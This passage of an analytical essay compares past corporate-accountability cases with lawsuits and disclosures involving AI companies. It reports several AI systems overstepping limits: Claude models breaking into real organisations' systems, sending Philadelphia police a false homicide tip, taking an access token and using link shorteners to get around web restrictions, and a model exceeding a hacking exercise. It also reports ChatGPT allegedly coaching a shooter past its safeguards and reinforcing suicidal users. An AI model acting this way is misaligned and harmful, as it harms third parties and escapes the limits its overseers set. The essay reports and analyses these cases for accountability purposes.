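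It took 16 years to get from Tennant's lawsuit to the first verdict for a resident with cancer. A copy of DuPont's files would not have shortened that time much, because the medical research caused the longest delay. Bilott's clients also had an advantage that Boulder lacks, because PFOA stays in the blood for years and nearly all the excess in those towns came from one factory. Nobody can trace the carbon dioxide over Colorado to a particular company's petrol.

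### Five conditions

Five conditions might explain why some documents had more effect than others. Critics may have a named victim who can plausibly say that the product injured him. The documents may concern a specific product decision, such as leaving out a part. A court or regulator may be able to order a remedy. A court or other body may be able to compel the company to produce more evidence. And the company may have publicly said the opposite of what its records show.

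| Case | Identified victim | Specific product decision | Available remedy | Power to compel evidence | Public denial | Result for critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto | Yes | Yes: delayed protecting the tank | Yes: a shield and a recall | Yes | Partly | Won |
| Tobacco | Yes, but jurors often blamed smokers | Yes: controlled nicotine | Partly: payments and limits on marketing | Yes | Yes, under oath | Won late |
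| Facebook | Yes | Yes: kept surgery filters | Yes: changes to the apps | Yes | Yes | Won |
| PFAS | Yes | Yes: kept PFOA | Yes: filters and a phase-out | Yes | Yes | Won late |
| Exxon | Not until 2025 | No: the dispute is about statements | Partly: money, but no fix for the climate | Yes | Yes | Unresolved; lost in New York |
| Uber | Partly: taxi drivers and its own | Partly: methods of expansion | Partly: labour and lobbying rules | Partly: inquiries without penalties | Little by 2022 | Few gains |

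Identified victims and specific product decisions best distinguish the four wins from the other two cases. All four had both from early on. An available remedy distinguishes them nearly as well, though tobacco fits awkwardly because no court could order a safe cigarette. These conditions tend to occur together, since knowing the decision about a part usually makes clear who was hurt and what to repair. Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

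A public denial and the power to compel evidence look less decisive, because critics of Exxon had both. The power to compel evidence may still be necessary, though not enough on its own, since nearly all the strongest evidence in the PFAS and tobacco cases came from discovery.

Even the pattern for victims and decisions could easily be luck. Suppose none of the five conditions matters and each is missing from two of the six cases. There are 15 ways to choose two cases from six, so any one condition has a 1 in 15 chance of being missing from exactly the two that critics didn't win. With five unrelated conditions, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 29 percent. The real risk is higher, because anyone who draws up such a list already knows how the cases ended and will tend to choose conditions that fit.

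The table's entries are also matters of judgement. The Oregon judge treated the oil companies' alleged deception as the wrongful act. Someone who agrees could say that Exxon's critics do have a specific decision to attack, though not one about the product. Differences outside the table may matter more. Oil companies are richer than DuPont, most voters buy their product, and federal law gives them a defence that was less available to carmakers and cigarette companies.

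Timing is perhaps the biggest problem in judging which documents failed. In 1990 tobacco would have counted as a loss for the industry's critics, although they already had dying smokers, many documents and decades of public denials. Boulder's suit was eight years old in 2026, half the time between Tennant's lawsuit and the first cancer verdict against DuPont. If a jury finds against the oil companies in 2028, Exxon will move to the critics' wins in the table, and a specific product decision will no longer look necessary for winning.

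## What have the families suing AI companies achieved?

The families have not yet won a verdict. Their cases have led a court to order the publication of a killer's conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Since parents began to sue, OpenAI and a smaller company, Character.AI, have also restricted what teenagers can do with their chatbots. The lack of a verdict means little yet, because the earliest of the main suits was filed only in October 2024. By comparison, Richard Grimshaw waited almost six years after his crash for a jury to find against Ford.

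### An account flagged in June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, a teenager named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. She lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged her account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026).

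About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The Wall Street Journal later revealed the debate, but summaries of its report differ on who made the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that management decided against it, while Fortune (2026) reports that the staff who debated the question made the decision. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account and did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

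On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were hurt. OpenAI approached the police after the shooting. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that, ten days after the shooting, the company publicly confirmed it had banned her the previous June without referring her to the police.

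Maya Gebala, who is 12, survived being shot in the head and neck. In March, her parents filed a claim in the British Columbia Supreme Court, saying her brain injury would leave her permanently disabled, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In late April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town: "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The following week, lawyers for Maya and six other victims sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco.

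NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes two main complaints in those suits. The first is that OpenAI should have alerted the police. The second is that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product because its design led it to reinforce violent thoughts instead of challenging them. The second complaint would stand even if OpenAI had no duty to alert anyone.

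### What OpenAI admits and what it denies

On September 2, thirty more people who had been at the school sued, including students, teachers and a principal. They added an allegation about motive, which *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports alongside the company's reply.

| Question | Plaintiffs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI know about the first account? | Yes | Yes. It flagged the account and banned it. |
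| Did staff think of telling the police? | Yes. The safety team saw a credible threat and recommended it. | Yes, but the activity did not meet the threshold for a referral. |
| Who decided against it? | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane took no part, and the investigators do not report to him. |
| Why? | To protect the company's image | Politics and public relations had nothing to do with it. |
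| Did OpenAI know about the second account? | It failed to stop her using one. | Not until after the shooting |

The charge against Lehane is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' account. Their lawyers made it "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but have no direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false". His denial carries some weight because it is specific enough that a single internal email could disprove it. But Kwon oversees both the investigators and the legal department, so he was defending his own teams.

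Much of the plaintiffs' case survives even if Kwon is right. OpenAI admits that it knew about the account, considered a referral, and didn't make one. Critics of Ford and the cigarette companies had to search for years to establish as much about what those companies knew. The two sides still dispute whether OpenAI made an honest mistake in applying a rule or put its reputation first. The second would be closer to intent, so the answer could decide whether the families can claim punitive damages.

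### British Columbia joins the plaintiffs

The provincial government hired lawyers in both countries in July (Hitchins, 2026, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*). The premier, David Eby, blamed the September suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, a move he called "inexcusable and disgraceful" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). On September 21 the province filed its own suit in San Francisco. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The RCMP is still investigating the shooting.

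OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia, where most of the witnesses are. In its motions to dismiss the victims' suits, the company said the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools that the province's courts were best placed to judge (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This is a reasonable argument about where to hold a trial, but it also suggests others to blame. Sharma replied that OpenAI's staff were in the United States when they decided not to report the account. The choice of country greatly affects how much the families could receive, since Canadian courts cap compensation for pain and suffering and rarely award large punitive damages.

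The plaintiffs won the dispute over the chat logs. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered them released on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had argued that the police investigation and the province's privacy law justified secrecy. Corley pointed out that the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything and that the province opposed sealing. OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages, but she found that the company had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. This finding is narrower than a ruling that the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, but lawyers in other chatbot cases will probably cite it.

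Reporters had made the order easier to win. Corley considered a blanket seal especially inappropriate because the press had already made many of the conversations public. Mother Jones, the magazine that made the Pinto memo famous, had done much of this reporting. In September it reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction. In November it reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later suggested improvements.

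Those articles relied on unnamed sources, and the logs should show whether the reporting was accurate. But the public may not see the worst passages soon, because Corley granted the plaintiffs' request to let the parties withhold conversations that gave tactical advice or guidance on making weapons. Identifying who at OpenAI decided not to call the police depends on the company's internal messages, not the logs.

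### Would a telephone call have stopped her?

British Columbia's lawyers wrote that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible but not certain. Eight months passed between the ban and the killings, and the police would have had to take the report seriously, find grounds to act, and do something that still had an effect the following February.

OpenAI says it notifies the police when a conversation shows an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A lower threshold would lead it to report more harmless people. Suppose 10,000 accounts a year looked as alarming as this one, and ten of their owners went on to attack someone. If OpenAI reported them all, the police would have ten chances to prevent an attack, but they would also investigate 9,990 people who were never going to hurt anyone, many of them writing fiction or venting. The plaintiffs can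 answer that OpenAI's reviewers had already read these conversations and, by their account, found a credible threat to real people. If internal records confirm that, the general difficulty of predicting violence becomes a much weaker excuse.

The plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. The best-known exception comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. In that 1976 case, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI can argue that it was not a therapist, but the families can argue that it read the messages, judged them dangerous enough to ban the writer, and was the only outsider who knew.

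Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts the whole approach. He told NPR that the reasons someone commits an atrocity are often unclear, and he regards the suits as an attempt to regulate speech. His point about causes is serious, since millions of people used the same model and didn't commit a shooting. But it doesn't rule out liability, because the test for causation in California is generally whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a harm can have several such factors.

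On the question of choice, though, the students are in the position of the waitress who breathed other people's smoke, not of the smoker.

### Suicides, delusions and a tapering schedule

Most of the other victims used the chatbots themselves. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots, which imitate fictional characters and companions. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reported that a federal judge refused in May 2025 to dismiss the case on that ground. The judge said only that she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, but later plaintiffs could still cite her decision to let the claim proceed. The case was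 in settlement talks by April 2026, so a jury may never hear it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. The company said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

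The 100 warnings could help either side. OpenAI can present them as a safeguard that worked as designed and that Raine ignored. His parents' lawyers can ask why, if the software detected a suicidal boy 100 times, OpenAI designed it to continue the conversation.

By January 2026, a San Francisco judge had coordinated 13 similar California suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that the parties could share evidence and argue common questions once. One plaintiffs' lawyer had objected, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination will probably lower each family's costs, which should make it harder for OpenAI to exhaust them one at a time, as R.J. Reynolds did with smokers.

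The 13 cases also include one about a man who killed his mother and then himself. His family's lawyers say ChatGPT had fed his delusions. A related federal suit covers the same deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explained that Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue in April because the state case might not resolve everything in it. His decision did not depend on whether the claims were true.

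On the same day, another California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The plaintiff, his former girlfriend, said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order changed little in practice, but it came within about a week of her suing.

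Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies, most of them about ChatGPT, before the September filings. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that, they say, ChatGPT drew up for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Four more people or families sued in San Francisco on October 14, including the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had made the boy believe someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

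### When the user was already ill

In many of these cases, the user was already unwell before using the chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who was already having intense delusions when he began sharing them with ChatGPT. He blames the chatbot for making them worse.

Deaths alone can't prove such a claim. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large will die whatever a chatbot tells them, and others may be alive because it told them to call a helpline. A list of lawsuits therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides overall.

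A court only has to decide whether the product contributed to one death, and American law does not excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually fragile. Someone who injures a person with brittle bones must pay for the broken bones. This principle helps a plaintiff whose existing illness became worse, but he still has to show that the chatbot made it worse, rather than the illness simply taking its course. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and not as something others legally caused, though they make exceptions.

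Unlike smokers and Instagram's users, the plaintiffs have transcripts. A lawyer can show jurors what a boy typed and how the chatbot replied, which is much closer to the harm than a survey of how girls felt about their bodies. But a transcript can't show what he would have done without the chatbot, and it also contains the pleas to seek help that OpenAI relies on. The epilepsy case may be easier if the family can prove that she followed the schedule and that stopping the drug killed her.

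### Ten states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). He is also conducting a criminal investigation into a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The alleged gunman had consulted ChatGPT.

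Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with their own lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) noted that the eight states filed separately but shared lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making its models flattering and human-like so that users would depend on them. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states on policy for the whole industry.

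Like New Mexico in its case against Meta, the states have chosen a claim that partly avoids the problem of causation. Their cases are less moving than those of individual families but may well be easier to win.

Texas sued OpenAI on October 23 and asked for the most. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, wants a court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to require approval of every new model by a court-appointed evaluator. That would be an unusual power for a county court, and Paxton may not get it. Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy funding from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT. Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, which had let users make fake pornographic images, including images of children.

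Musk's money gives OpenAI an easy reply, though it doesn't make the allegations false. The similar wording of the states' complaints gives it another. Paxton's office complained that minors had become addicted to "a tool that fakes human compassion". EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) shows that Florida's lawyers had written almost the same sentence in June, with "feigns" instead of "fakes". Nine of the ten attorneys general are Republicans. The states that sued Meta were more evenly mixed by party, which made that case harder to dismiss as partisan.

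### Restrictions without a verdict

The critics have done best with the press. Reporters can state as fact that OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter and told no one, because OpenAI acknowledges it. They have been more careful with accusations the company denies, and NPR ran Kwon's reply at length. Most coverage of the suicides still presents ChatGPT's responsibility as the families' claim.

It is harder to say whom the public blames. Ten attorneys general and a premier presumably think suing OpenAI will not lose them votes, but this is weak evidence about what voters believe. People blamed smokers for smoking and users for Facebook's effects, so they may also blame a suicidal adult, or his family, more than the chatbot, though they are less likely to blame the students at Tumbler Ridge.

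AI companies have changed their products much sooner than cigarette companies or Instagram did. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). It introduced parental controls a month later. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, which were its main attraction. The companies also faced pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, but the timing of OpenAI's list was probably not a coincidence.

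California passed a law in October 2025 that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. A state senator proposed it three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it.

After the first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI said it had improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress and connects people with local help. The company chose these measures itself and can change them. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws requiring AI companies to report violent threats, so that people who profit from the product no longer decide whether to report them.

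## Which internal records of AI companies can advocates obtain?

AI companies publish a great deal about their own models' failures. Records of who decided what before a harm are much harder for advocates to get, because they usually come out only when a court compels a company to produce them or an employee leaks them. Recent laws require more reporting, but much of it goes to regulators rather than the public.

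### Lawsuits and sealed files

Discovery in a lawsuit can reach more internal records than any other method, because a company can't refuse a valid demand just to avoid embarrassment. In a copyright suit by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order two months later. A protective order limits access to the lawyers and their experts, so the public has not seen the conversations.

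In large American cases, the two sides usually agree on a protective order at the start. The company's lawyers then mark documents confidential as they produce them, often thousands at a time, without a judge reviewing any. A document is more likely to become public once someone attaches it to an important motion or shows it to a jury, because courts then demand stronger reasons for secrecy. Meta's abandoned study of people who gave up Facebook became public this way. Reporters and advocacy groups can also ask a judge to unseal records in someone else's case, which costs far less than suing.

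If a company settles early, its internal records may never become public. If Character.AI settles with Megan Garcia, its internal discussions of how its characters treated teenagers could stay in the lawyers' files permanently. It would be unfair to expect a bereaved parent to refuse a settlement so that other people can read the documents.

States have more freedom to hold out for access to records. Minnesota did so with the cigarette companies, though the states that sued Meta settled for less access. Ten states are now suing OpenAI, and advocates who want its records would do well to press the attorneys general before settlement talks begin. Florida is promising because a 1990 statute forbids its courts to conceal information about a public hazard, including a product that has injured people and is likely to do so again. The statute may help if Florida's case stays in state court.

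### What Musk's lawsuit opened

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and later started a competitor. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the mission he had funded. The trial record contained 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

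Some striking records came out before the trial. In private notes from 2017, Brockman considered declaring commitment to the non-profit and wrote that if they formed a company three months later, "it was a lie". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, testified about a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

None of this produced a finding about OpenAI's conduct. On May 18, 2026, the jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that jurors never weighed whether the founders had broken their promises. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's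 finding (Fortune, 2026).

The exhibits stay public anyway, but they mostly concern money, control and promises to donors, so they add little about what OpenAI knew of its products' dangers. American courts generally don't accept evidence of someone's character as proof of what he did on a particular occasion, so a lawyer for one of the families may not be able to use Sutskever's memo to show that Altman lies. Advocates also can't count on another lawsuit like this one, which required a very rich plaintiff with a grudge and a rival business.

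### Meta's rules for its chatbots

A single employee with access can leak a company's internal records if they are willing to take the risk. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, who had worked with Frances Haugen when he was at the Wall Street Journal, reported on Meta's internal rules for its AI chatbots. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

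Meta's rules are stronger evidence than the famous Instagram slide, which recorded what some girls had told researchers, because they show what the company had decided to permit. Meta could hardly blame a junior author or a small sample. It confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. According to the document, the responses it permitted weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but Meta had still labeled them acceptable.

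Senator Edward J. Markey's office argued in a letter that Meta had left the rules alone until Reuters made them public. Meta actually changed them shortly before publication, when Reuters sent questions, but that does little to help its case. Four weeks after the article, the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into companion chatbots. The rules don't show that a chatbot harmed any particular child, so a family suing Meta would still have to prove that with its own child's conversations.

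### Reports that go to regulators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires the most of those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

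Companies also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The public can't request those reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or gets hurt, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

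California's SB 53 may help critics more in a later lawsuit than when a company first publishes a report. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full text for five years, and a plaintiff who sues in that time can request it in discovery. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, could therefore punish concealment without showing that it injured anyone.

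New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. They require developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply with its demands for documents up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public gets a summary of the training data but sees little of the safety documentation.

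The three laws leave advocates dependent on officials who may not act on what they read. A company's own reports can leave advocates in a similar position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blacked out some passages in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It let its technical employees read the redacted passages and promised to show them to some outside reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

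### Ninety pages of warnings to investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. The filing's risk section takes up 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section's length at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The company tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

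A filing that warns of every conceivable risk is poor evidence that anyone knew of a particular fault. A company that leaves out an important risk can be liable to the people who buy its shares, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. That is a fair criticism of securities law, which exists to protect investors.

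A filing is more useful to advocates when the company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook had warned investors that misuse of its users' data could hurt the business, and investors sued because Cambridge Analytica had already misused that data. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court left the ruling in place in 2024. Anthropic now has to be careful not to describe events that have already happened as things that could happen.

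Once an AI company is public, an advocate could also buy a share and ask to see some of its files. Delaware, where Anthropic incorporated, lets shareholders inspect certain corporate records, such as board minutes, if they have a proper purpose connected with their investment. But the state narrowed this right in 2025, and curiosity about catastrophic risk might not count as a proper purpose unless the risk also threatened the share price.

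### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

AI developers publish much of the equivalent of the internal research that critics of the cigarette companies waited decades to read. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) describes a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

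In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three had not noticed, so the break-ins would probably have stayed secret without the disclosure. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case that the first search had missed. Staff found it while gathering records for METR to investigate.

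Anthropic's next large disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came out on October 9. It described Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a form it should have left alone, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) details several cases, including one in which Claude took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying.

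The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it opened a page about an unsolved murder and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It also wrote that it remembered someone matching the description, though the site described no one. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police website marked the tip as spam and never passed it on.

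The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly all of the delay was in detection. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the police say they heard nine days later, on October 7. Anthropic gives the date as October 8, when it had finished its technical review. Nine or ten days is a long time to leave a false lead in a murder file, but it is far shorter than the three decades between Brown & Williamson's private admission about nicotine and its chief executive's denial to Congress.

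Anthropic controlled nearly everything else that outsiders learned. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which incidents occurred. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether Claude did this once in a hundred runs or once in ten million. No one outside the company verified the report. Anthropic also withheld the names of most of the organisations, at their request and to protect their systems. The Philadelphia case is public because the police issued their own press release.

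That release changed the story. Anthropic had prepared a mild account, in which the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and came mostly from "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The police spoke of real victims and grieving families, and several headlines used the police's words. Advocates gained a credible critic with no stake in AI policy, though they had not found the incident or supplied the frame.

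Other developers have been less forthcoming. Bot Mutiny also noted reports that Google's Gemini had guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Government testers can sometimes publish without waiting for the developer. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model, Mythos 5, had exceeded the limits of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that this happened in nine of 43 runs.

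### Known and released anyway?

A company that publishes information about harm largely avoids the charge of concealment, but only for what it has published. If Anthropic's internal records showed that it had reported the mild cases and withheld a serious one, its earlier openness would make the charge more damaging, because readers had assumed the reports were complete. Nothing made public so far suggests this, but only a court, or a reviewer with the access METR received, could rule it out.

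A company that publishes a danger in its product also exposes itself to a different charge, that it knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had shown "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" when they operated a computer's screen and mouse. In some tests they had knowingly helped, in small ways, with efforts toward chemical weapons, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic was selling both models at the time. If someone ever used one of them in an attack, the victims would cite that passage near the top of their complaint, and Anthropic could not deny writing it.

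Anthropic would reply that any company that tests properly will find faults in its product, and that it published these because it judged the remaining risk small. That is a good answer if the judgement was sound and the safeguards were in proportion to the risk. Ford could have said nearly the same about its crash tests, but it was hurt because it had put off a cheap fix. A disclosure is much less useful to advocates when no comparable fix was available.

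Jurors might not be so careful, since Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies for weighing a risk. His experiments don't show whether disclosure would soften that response. Cigarette warning labels are a discouraging precedent for critics, because tobacco companies used them to argue that smokers had accepted the danger. An AI company could make the same argument against a customer who had read its reports, though such customers may be rare. It couldn't use that argument against the Philadelphia police, who had not chosen to use Claude.

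If advocates treat each voluntary report as a scandal while companies that publish nothing get no attention, they give every developer a reason to publish less. SB 53's mandatory reporting reduces this problem for catastrophic risks, but not for something like the police tip, which probably falls outside the law's definition of an incident.

### What would prove knowledge?

Good evidence that a company knew of a danger would name the particular fault, date from before the harm, reach someone with the power to act, and show that this person chose to go ahead anyway. Ford's 1971 report on fuel tanks met all four criteria. The AI records that have come to light so far meet them less fully.

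| Record | Names the particular danger? | Predates the harm? | Reached someone who could act? | Shows a choice to go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's fuel-tank report, 1971 | Yes | Yes, by 13 months | Yes, vice presidents | Yes, it recommended waiting |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Yes | Depends on the child's case | Yes | Yes, they permitted the behaviour |
| OpenAI's messages about the Tumbler Ridge account (not public) | Probably | Yes, by eight months | Disputed | Probably, since no one called the police |
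| Anthropic's October report | Yes | Only for later harms | Yes | No, it cut off web access for its internal tests |
| Anthropic's warning to investors | No | Only for later harms | Yes | No |

A public denial would add the charge of lying, but it isn't needed to show knowledge.

AI companies' records can be weaker evidence of what managers knew than the tobacco papers were, because no person may have read them. Someone wrote each tobacco memo, and usually someone else received it. When Claude sent the false tip, Anthropic's computers stored a full account of it the same night, but no person is known to have read it for ten weeks. After the break-ins, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and its software passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer look. No court would say that Anthropic's managers knew what was in all those transcripts. A plaintiff could argue that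 they should have known, which may be enough for negligence but usually not for punitive damages.

Alerts are better evidence than transcripts because they presumably record when the company learned of a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the attempt and notifies a human. A critic would most like to find a series of such alerts about one fault, a message from a safety researcher proposing a fix and its cost, and an executive's reply, sent before release, declining the fix.

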